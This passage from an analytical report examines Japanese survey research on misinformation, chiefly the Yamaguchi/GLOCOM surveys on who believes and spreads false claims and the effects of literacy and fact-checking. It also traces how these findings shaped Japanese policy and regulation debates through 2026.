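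By this measure, 28% believed that North Korea launched missiles whenever the Japanese government was in trouble because the two were secretly working together, and 18% believed that critics of the Abe government received money or people from foreign governments. When Hata prompted respondents to think of themselves as "ordinary Japanese", belief in the North Korea rumour rose to 37%. The words "average" and "most Japanese" had no such effect. Because Hata assigned the prompts at random, this result is better evidence of causation than any of the correlations from Yamaguchi's surveys.

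In 2021 about 2,000 people read an invented news report about the origin of the coronavirus. People with more political knowledge were more inclined to believe the version that blamed the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Hata attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which people use what they know to defend what they already think. But the report is a poor test of gullibility, because the origin of the virus is still disputed and a knowledgeable person may have had reasons to find the laboratory story plausible.

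Hata's result also seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that people interested in news recognise slightly more falsehoods, but interest is different from knowledge, and Hata measured belief among everyone, not only among people who had already met the claim. An election would be a good setting for measuring both interest and knowledge. Morihiro Ogasahara and Hiroshi Yamaguchi, in *An empirical study for analyzing factors causing systematic misperception of news information*, planned a survey around a lower house election to study why people misjudge what is true in the news. (Hiroshi Yamaguchi, of Komazawa University, is not the Yamaguchi of the GLOCOM surveys.) Their status report for fiscal 2020 describes preparatory work, so it neither supports nor contradicts the GLOCOM results.

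### How claims travel, and why

In 2024, people who encountered a false claim passed it on 17.3% of the time, though Yamaguchi and colleagues describe this figure as a share of people. Health claims spread most, at 23.8%. Among those who spread a claim, 48.1% told family, friends or acquaintances in conversation, 27.0% reposted it on social media and 20.5% pressed "like". Among spreaders in their sixties, 67.4% did so in conversation. People spread claims that favoured conservatives more publicly than other claims, with 38.0% passing them on in conversation and 34.4% reposting them.

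Conversation also ranked first in September 2020, followed by messaging apps and then Twitter. In interviews accompanying the 2024 survey, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the five participants had shared false information almost entirely face to face. They had mostly shared claims that concerned their health or money, or that made good conversation with friends and colleagues. Respondents trusted conversation with people they knew about as much as television and newspapers (3.78 against 3.77 on a six-point scale), and they seldom verified what they heard there.

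When spreading is measured by audience size, fewer than 1% of people in the 2020 survey accounted for about 95% of it. Yamaguchi called someone a superspreader if they had unknowingly passed false claims to at least 100 family members, friends and acquaintances, or to at least 10,000 people on social media. The social media figure counts followers, not people who saw the post, so it exaggerates the reach of large accounts. This measure treats one post to 10,000 followers as equal to 2,000 conversations with five friends each. The superspreaders were not especially stubborn, and corrections on social media tended to change their minds.

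In 2024, 30.0% of people who had spread a claim without realising it was false said they did so because it was interesting, and 29.2% because it seemed important. Wanting to express anger or anxiety was a reason for 23.3%, and was more common for claims favouring conservatives. For health claims, people more often said that the claim was amusing or surprising, or that it would give them something to talk about. Only 7.8% said they had acted on impulse, while 13.2% wanted to ask someone else whether the claim was true.

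Young people spread false claims at higher rates than older people. The rate was 24.2% for people in their twenties, 20.8% for teenagers and 18.6% for people in their thirties. But age made no difference in the regression, which held media use, literacy and the other factors constant. Young people's heavy use of social media may explain part of the gap, since people who spent longer on social media spread more false claims and people who spent longer with television and newspapers spread fewer.

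Each step away from the political centre in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 3, added 1.3 percentage points to the likelihood of spreading a false claim. Conservatives and liberals did not differ clearly. People with extreme views were no worse than others at recognising false claims, so being easier to fool does not explain why they spread more of them. Interest in news had a larger effect, adding 1.9 points for each step on a seven-point scale. The people who follow the news most closely recognise slightly more false claims but also pass more of them on. Women were 2.4 points less likely than men to spread a false claim, and graduates were 2.8 points less likely than people without a degree.

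## How the findings entered Japanese policy debate

Yamaguchi presented most of his results to the government himself. He reported survey findings to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) study group on platform services in April 2021 and March 2023, and to one of the ministry's policy committees in February 2023. In November 2023 he addressed a new MIC study group on keeping online information sound.

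Yamaguchi was by then a member of that new group. He also sat on the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Council and on an education ministry committee on teaching responsible behaviour online. He was therefore both supplying evidence to the government and advising it on how to use that evidence. LINE Yahoo, which runs the LINE messaging app, appointed him to its expert panel on democracy in the digital age, which reported in March 2024.

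### What MIC cited and what it adopted

The clearest official use of the surveys is in *Spreading Disinformation and Misinformation on the Internet*, a section of MIC's 2023 White Paper. The section reproduces a regression on vaccine claims from the 2021 wave. Each extra point of media literacy made people 12% more likely to recognise a false claim and 9% less likely to spread one. The figures for information literacy were 1.8% and 2%. These are almost certainly percentage points, because a 9-point change per step gives 27 points over the full scale from 1 to 4, which matches the 27.1-point gap Yamaguchi reports between the lowest and highest scores.

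MIC generalised this vaccine result, stating that more literate people recognise more false information and spread less of it. The 2024 wave supports only the claim about spreading, since it found no clear relation between literacy and recognition. MIC could not have known this in 2023, but the White Paper is no longer good evidence that literacy helps people recognise false information.

MIC also cited Yamaguchi's February presentation as the source for the case of a Japanese website that disguised xenophobic falsehoods as news to make money. To show how often people encounter false information, the ministry used its own survey, in which about 30% of respondents said they came across it at least once a week.

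It is hard to show that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) adopted anything because of the surveys. In June 2022 it published a course called "Facing the Internet: How to avoid being deceived by disinformation and misinformation". Yamaguchi helped develop the course and a guide that instructors can read aloud to teach it. But MIC dates the work to fiscal 2021, which ended in March 2022, and the report on the 2021 survey came out a month later.

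Others were already promoting fact-checking and literacy, and the Disinformation Countermeasures Forum (2022) gave each a chapter in its March report. Yamaguchi had recommended both to MIC in April 2021, so his earlier surveys may have had some influence. The 2021 survey wave probably strengthened the case for a policy that was already under way.

### Literacy education for all ages

Yamaguchi wants media and information literacy taught to people of every age, through schools, courses and campaigns with influencers. The 2024 survey gives good evidence that older people have had less of this teaching. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that around 70% of respondents had never learned how online information works, how to check it or why falsehoods spread. More than half of people in their teens and twenties had learned nearly all of these topics, but the share fell steeply with age.

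It is less clear whether teaching would help. Of people who had learned about online information, 8.8% said they did not usually check whether something was true, compared with 32.1% of people who had not. But those who had learned about it were younger and may already have been more careful. Checking more often also helps little if people use ineffective methods, and the most common methods showed no benefit in the 2024 regression.

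All five people interviewed already compared sources and trusted none completely, yet one thought someone had probably caused the Noto earthquake artificially. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that basic lessons about not relying on a single source would teach these people nothing new.

Warnings also slow readers down. In an experiment in the 2024 survey, people told that headlines might contain misinformation took 18 seconds longer to choose the most interesting of five. The team counts the delay as a harm caused by false information, but it could equally be a harm caused by telling people to be suspicious.

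The team recommends teaching through online videos, which 28.1% of respondents wanted, while 4.1% wanted workshops. The survey measured people's preferences, and a workshop might still teach them more. A trial that assigned people to a video, a workshop or no course would help show which works better, especially if it included true claims and tested people again months later. Yamaguchi told MIC in March 2023 that courses need repeated testing to see how long the skills last.

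### Does fact-checking change minds?

A randomised experiment in the 2024 report provides better evidence for more fact-checking. Yamaguchi and colleagues asked people to judge the claim that COVID-19 vaccination causes miscarriage, on a seven-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely wrong". At first, 40.3% judged it wrong and 50.2% did not know.

The team then randomly divided everyone who had not judged the claim wrong into four groups. Three groups each read a real correction, from the health ministry, BuzzFeed Japan or the newspaper Yomiuri, and the control group read nothing. All four then answered the same question again.

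| Correction | Judged the claim wrong afterwards | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | 49.7% | 43.9 points |
| BuzzFeed Japan | 53.9% | 48.1 points |
| Yomiuri | 58.8% | 53.0 points |
| None (control) | 5.8% | – |

These differences are too large to be chance, but they probably exaggerate the effect. The team counted only people who passed a quiz on the article, so the three corrected groups consist of attentive readers. If a third of the health ministry's readers had failed the quiz and none of them had changed their minds, the share judging the claim wrong would have been about 33%, still far above 5.8%. The experiment also covered only one claim, and it cannot show how long the effect lasts because it measured opinions straight after reading.

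The ranking of the three sources is much less certain. The articles differed in wording and content as well as publisher, so the Yomiuri article may simply have been clearer. The team reports that every gap between the three was significant at p < 0.001, but the survey seems too small for that. If the participants came from the 5,000 people in the main survey, each group had at most about 750 members, and the gaps of four and five points would give p-values of roughly 0.10 and 0.06. The team uses the ranking to argue that the mass media should do more fact-checking, but the experiment is weak evidence for preferring one publisher over another.

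*Literacy is necessary to understand Fact-Checking* (Tanihara and Yamaguchi, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with less encouraging results. People judged real-world false claims before and after seeing a correction, and many still believed them afterwards. Corrections helped people with higher information literacy more. For COVID-19 claims, corrections on government websites worked better than those on social media. Tanihara and Yamaguchi warn that spreading corrections indiscriminately on social media could backfire among people who lack the literacy to understand them.

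In 2024, only 8.9% of respondents had ever visited any of the fact-checking sites on the team's list. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore want search engines and social networks to display corrections prominently. They note that in February 2024 neither Google nor Meta was working with Japanese fact-checkers to do this, although both did so abroad.

Public bodies were respondents' most popular choice of fact-checker (35.0%), ahead of television and newspaper companies (32.6%), but Yamaguchi's team warns that a government could dismiss inconvenient political claims as false. Hiroyuki Fujishiro (2021), who studies how fake news spreads in Japan, found that partisans used fact-checks to attack opponents during elections. Yamaguchi has proposed that an independent panel review each fact-checking organisation every year. The panel could expose bias in which claims an organisation chooses to check,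 but it could not stop partisans from sharing only the corrections that suit them.

### Could false stories swing an election?

Yamaguchi has repeatedly told officials that false information could affect election results. His evidence is the experiment with the false stories about Abe and Renho, in which weak supporters were the most likely to lower their support. He dates the experiment to the fiscal 2019 survey. He counts only people who believed the story, some of whom had first heard it from the questionnaire. His slides show the size of the effect only in charts, with no comparison group.

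The experiment therefore starts with people who already believed the story. To estimate the story's effect on an election, researchers would also need to know how many voters had heard it, how many of those believed it, and how many believers changed their vote rather than just liking a politician less.

Yamaguchi's claim that false information could change an election result is reasonable, but his data do not show how often it would. Suppose a false story about a candidate reaches 10% of voters, half of those voters believe it, and a tenth of the believers (this last figure is a guess) switch to the rival. The story would then move 0.5% of voters and change the gap between the candidates by one percentage point. That could decide a close race, though false stories about the rival might cancel it out.

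### Platforms and advertising

Yamaguchi also wants platform companies to publish Japan-specific information about how they deal with false content, and to answer users in Japanese. The surveys offer little direct support for this because they measure users' behavior rather than companies'. In March 2023 he showed MIC that ordinary users had little interest in such information. He made the sensible policy argument that transparency is useful when officials and companies use the results to choose better measures.

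Yamaguchi's proposal to cut off advertising income relies on individual cases. During the 2016 American presidential election, students in North Macedonia produced large numbers of false stories, and some of their websites earned more than $2,000 a day. The creator of the xenophobic Japanese site also told reporters that the site was meant to make money. The surveys cover why people pass false claims on, but not why anyone invents them, so they cannot show how much false content would disappear without advertising income.

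### The argument over regulation

Yamaguchi reported in his 2022 book that 74% of people thought fake news needed legal regulation. He still advises caution, because he expects such laws to grow in scope. A government might begin with a narrow ban that does some good, then extend it to cover criticism of itself. He thinks this is especially likely with false information because it is hard to define.

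Yamaguchi's main examples are Malaysia and Russia. According to Yamaguchi, Malaysia's government under Najib Razak investigated its rival Mahathir Mohamad under a fake news law that carried up to six years in prison. Parliament voted to repeal the law in 2019. Russia bans reports that the authorities consider fake. Yamaguchi also worries about Germany, where platforms could delete lawful posts to avoid fines of up to €50 million.

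The Malaysian and Russian cases show that governments can abuse these laws, but not that Japan's government would. The 2024 report acknowledges that similar laws can have very different effects depending on who enforces them and how free the country is. The 74% figure does not settle the matter either, because it shows public demand for regulation, which could mean anything from prison for people who post falsehoods to reporting duties for platforms.

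The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, argued for firmer rules. It proposed that the government and platforms regulate disinformation jointly under a code of conduct, and called for a centre to gather information on foreign interference. It compared Japan with seven other countries and regions and found that Japan had no body to detect such interference and no law to investigate and punish interference in elections.

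Rules can be made firmer without punishing speakers. Eijiro Mizutani, a media law scholar at Kansai University, points out that the European Union's code on disinformation does not directly regulate or punish the people who spread it. Companies that sign the code are asked to cut advertising income for disinformation, make political advertising transparent and support fact-checkers. Yamaguchi wants platforms to do much the same, so the disagreement is largely about whether the law should require it.

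The European approach weakens his argument about laws growing in scope, because officials do not have to rule on each person's claim. But companies may still delete too much, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks from disinformation, with penalties of up to 6% of annual revenue.

From 2023 Yamaguchi extended his argument to generative AI. In March he showed MIC that three English words were enough to create a convincing picture of a disaster in Shizuoka, where a fake flood image had circulated in 2022. In November he predicted that within a year or two people would be unable to identify AI-made text, images or video by eye, and that they would begin to doubt real footage too. He opposed banning generative AI and called instead for detection tools that anyone could use and for technology that shows who published an item. The 2024 survey cannot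 test these predictions because its participants saw only written claims.

### Google's part in the surveys

Google, GLOCOM's partner in Innovation Nippon, has an interest in this debate because it owns YouTube and sells advertising. Yamaguchi and Tanihara acknowledge support from both Google Japan and a public research grant in their study of how false information spreads. MIC's White Paper credits only GLOCOM for the literacy results, so its readers would not learn from it that a platform company had helped to run the series.

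Some of Yamaguchi's advice suits Google, because literacy courses and fact-checking would probably cost the company less than binding regulation. But he also wants platforms to give up advertising income from false content, and his team pointed out that Google was doing less with fact-checkers in Japan than abroad.

Google's involvement may matter more for the choice of questions. The surveys cover users' literacy, trust and checking habits in detail, but provide little information about how platforms' recommendation systems bring false claims to them. This focus leads to advice about changing users' behavior. It could arise without any pressure from Google, because users are much easier to study with a questionnaire than algorithms are. Correcting the imbalance would require data from the platforms, which Yamaguchi has asked companies to share with researchers.

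The expert panel for the 2024 report, which recommended more fact-checking, included the editor of the Japan Fact-check Center and the association that runs it. Their experience was useful, but they stood to gain from that recommendation. This is another reason to give more weight to the randomised experiment than to the panel's opinions.

### Law and policy after 2023

Japan had long left each platform to decide how to handle false information. In a summary of a research project that ended in March 2024, Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo wrote that people in Japan had begun to discuss whether the country needed a legal framework like those in Europe and America.

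Parliament passed the Information Distribution Platform Act in 2024, and it took effect in April 2025. The law requires large platforms to respond promptly when people ask them to remove posts that violate their rights, and to publish their removal rules and results. The publication requirement is close to the transparency Yamaguchi had recommended. But the law is mainly a response to online abuse, and it does not ban false information as such.

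The government has gone further on foreign disinformation. The science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai (2025) reports that it decided to strengthen its response through the Cabinet Secretariat, while the foreign and defence ministries collect information on false claims from abroad. This is closer to the Sasakawa proposal than to Yamaguchi's surveys, which don't cover whether a claim came from a foreign government.

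Existing criminal law also covers some domestic cases of false information, and Yamaguchi has advised the government to enforce it strictly. During the 2024 election for governor of Hyogo, for example, people falsely posted that the candidate Kazumi Inamura was promoting voting rights for foreigners, and her supporters' association filed a criminal complaint under the election law.

Fact-checking in Japan has also grown. In March 2023, Yamaguchi told the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that no Japanese organisation belonged to the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the field. The Japan Fact-check Center has since joined. Its editor, Daisuke Furuta, reports that it now publishes more than 40 items a month, including videos, up from 10, and that it published 25 fact-checks on the 2026 general election.

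MIC has meanwhile continued to collect its own evidence, including a May 2024 survey by Mizuho Research & Technologies on who should deal with problems on the internet and how. The ministry also funds the development and testing of countermeasures. One project, by the company 新領域安全保障研究所 (2026) ("New Domain Security Research Institute"), combined a global review of research with tests in Japan. In its March 2026 report, the company argued that existing studies rely too heavily on data from English-speaking countries. Yamaguchi's surveys fill part of that gap, but MIC now has other Japanese data as well.
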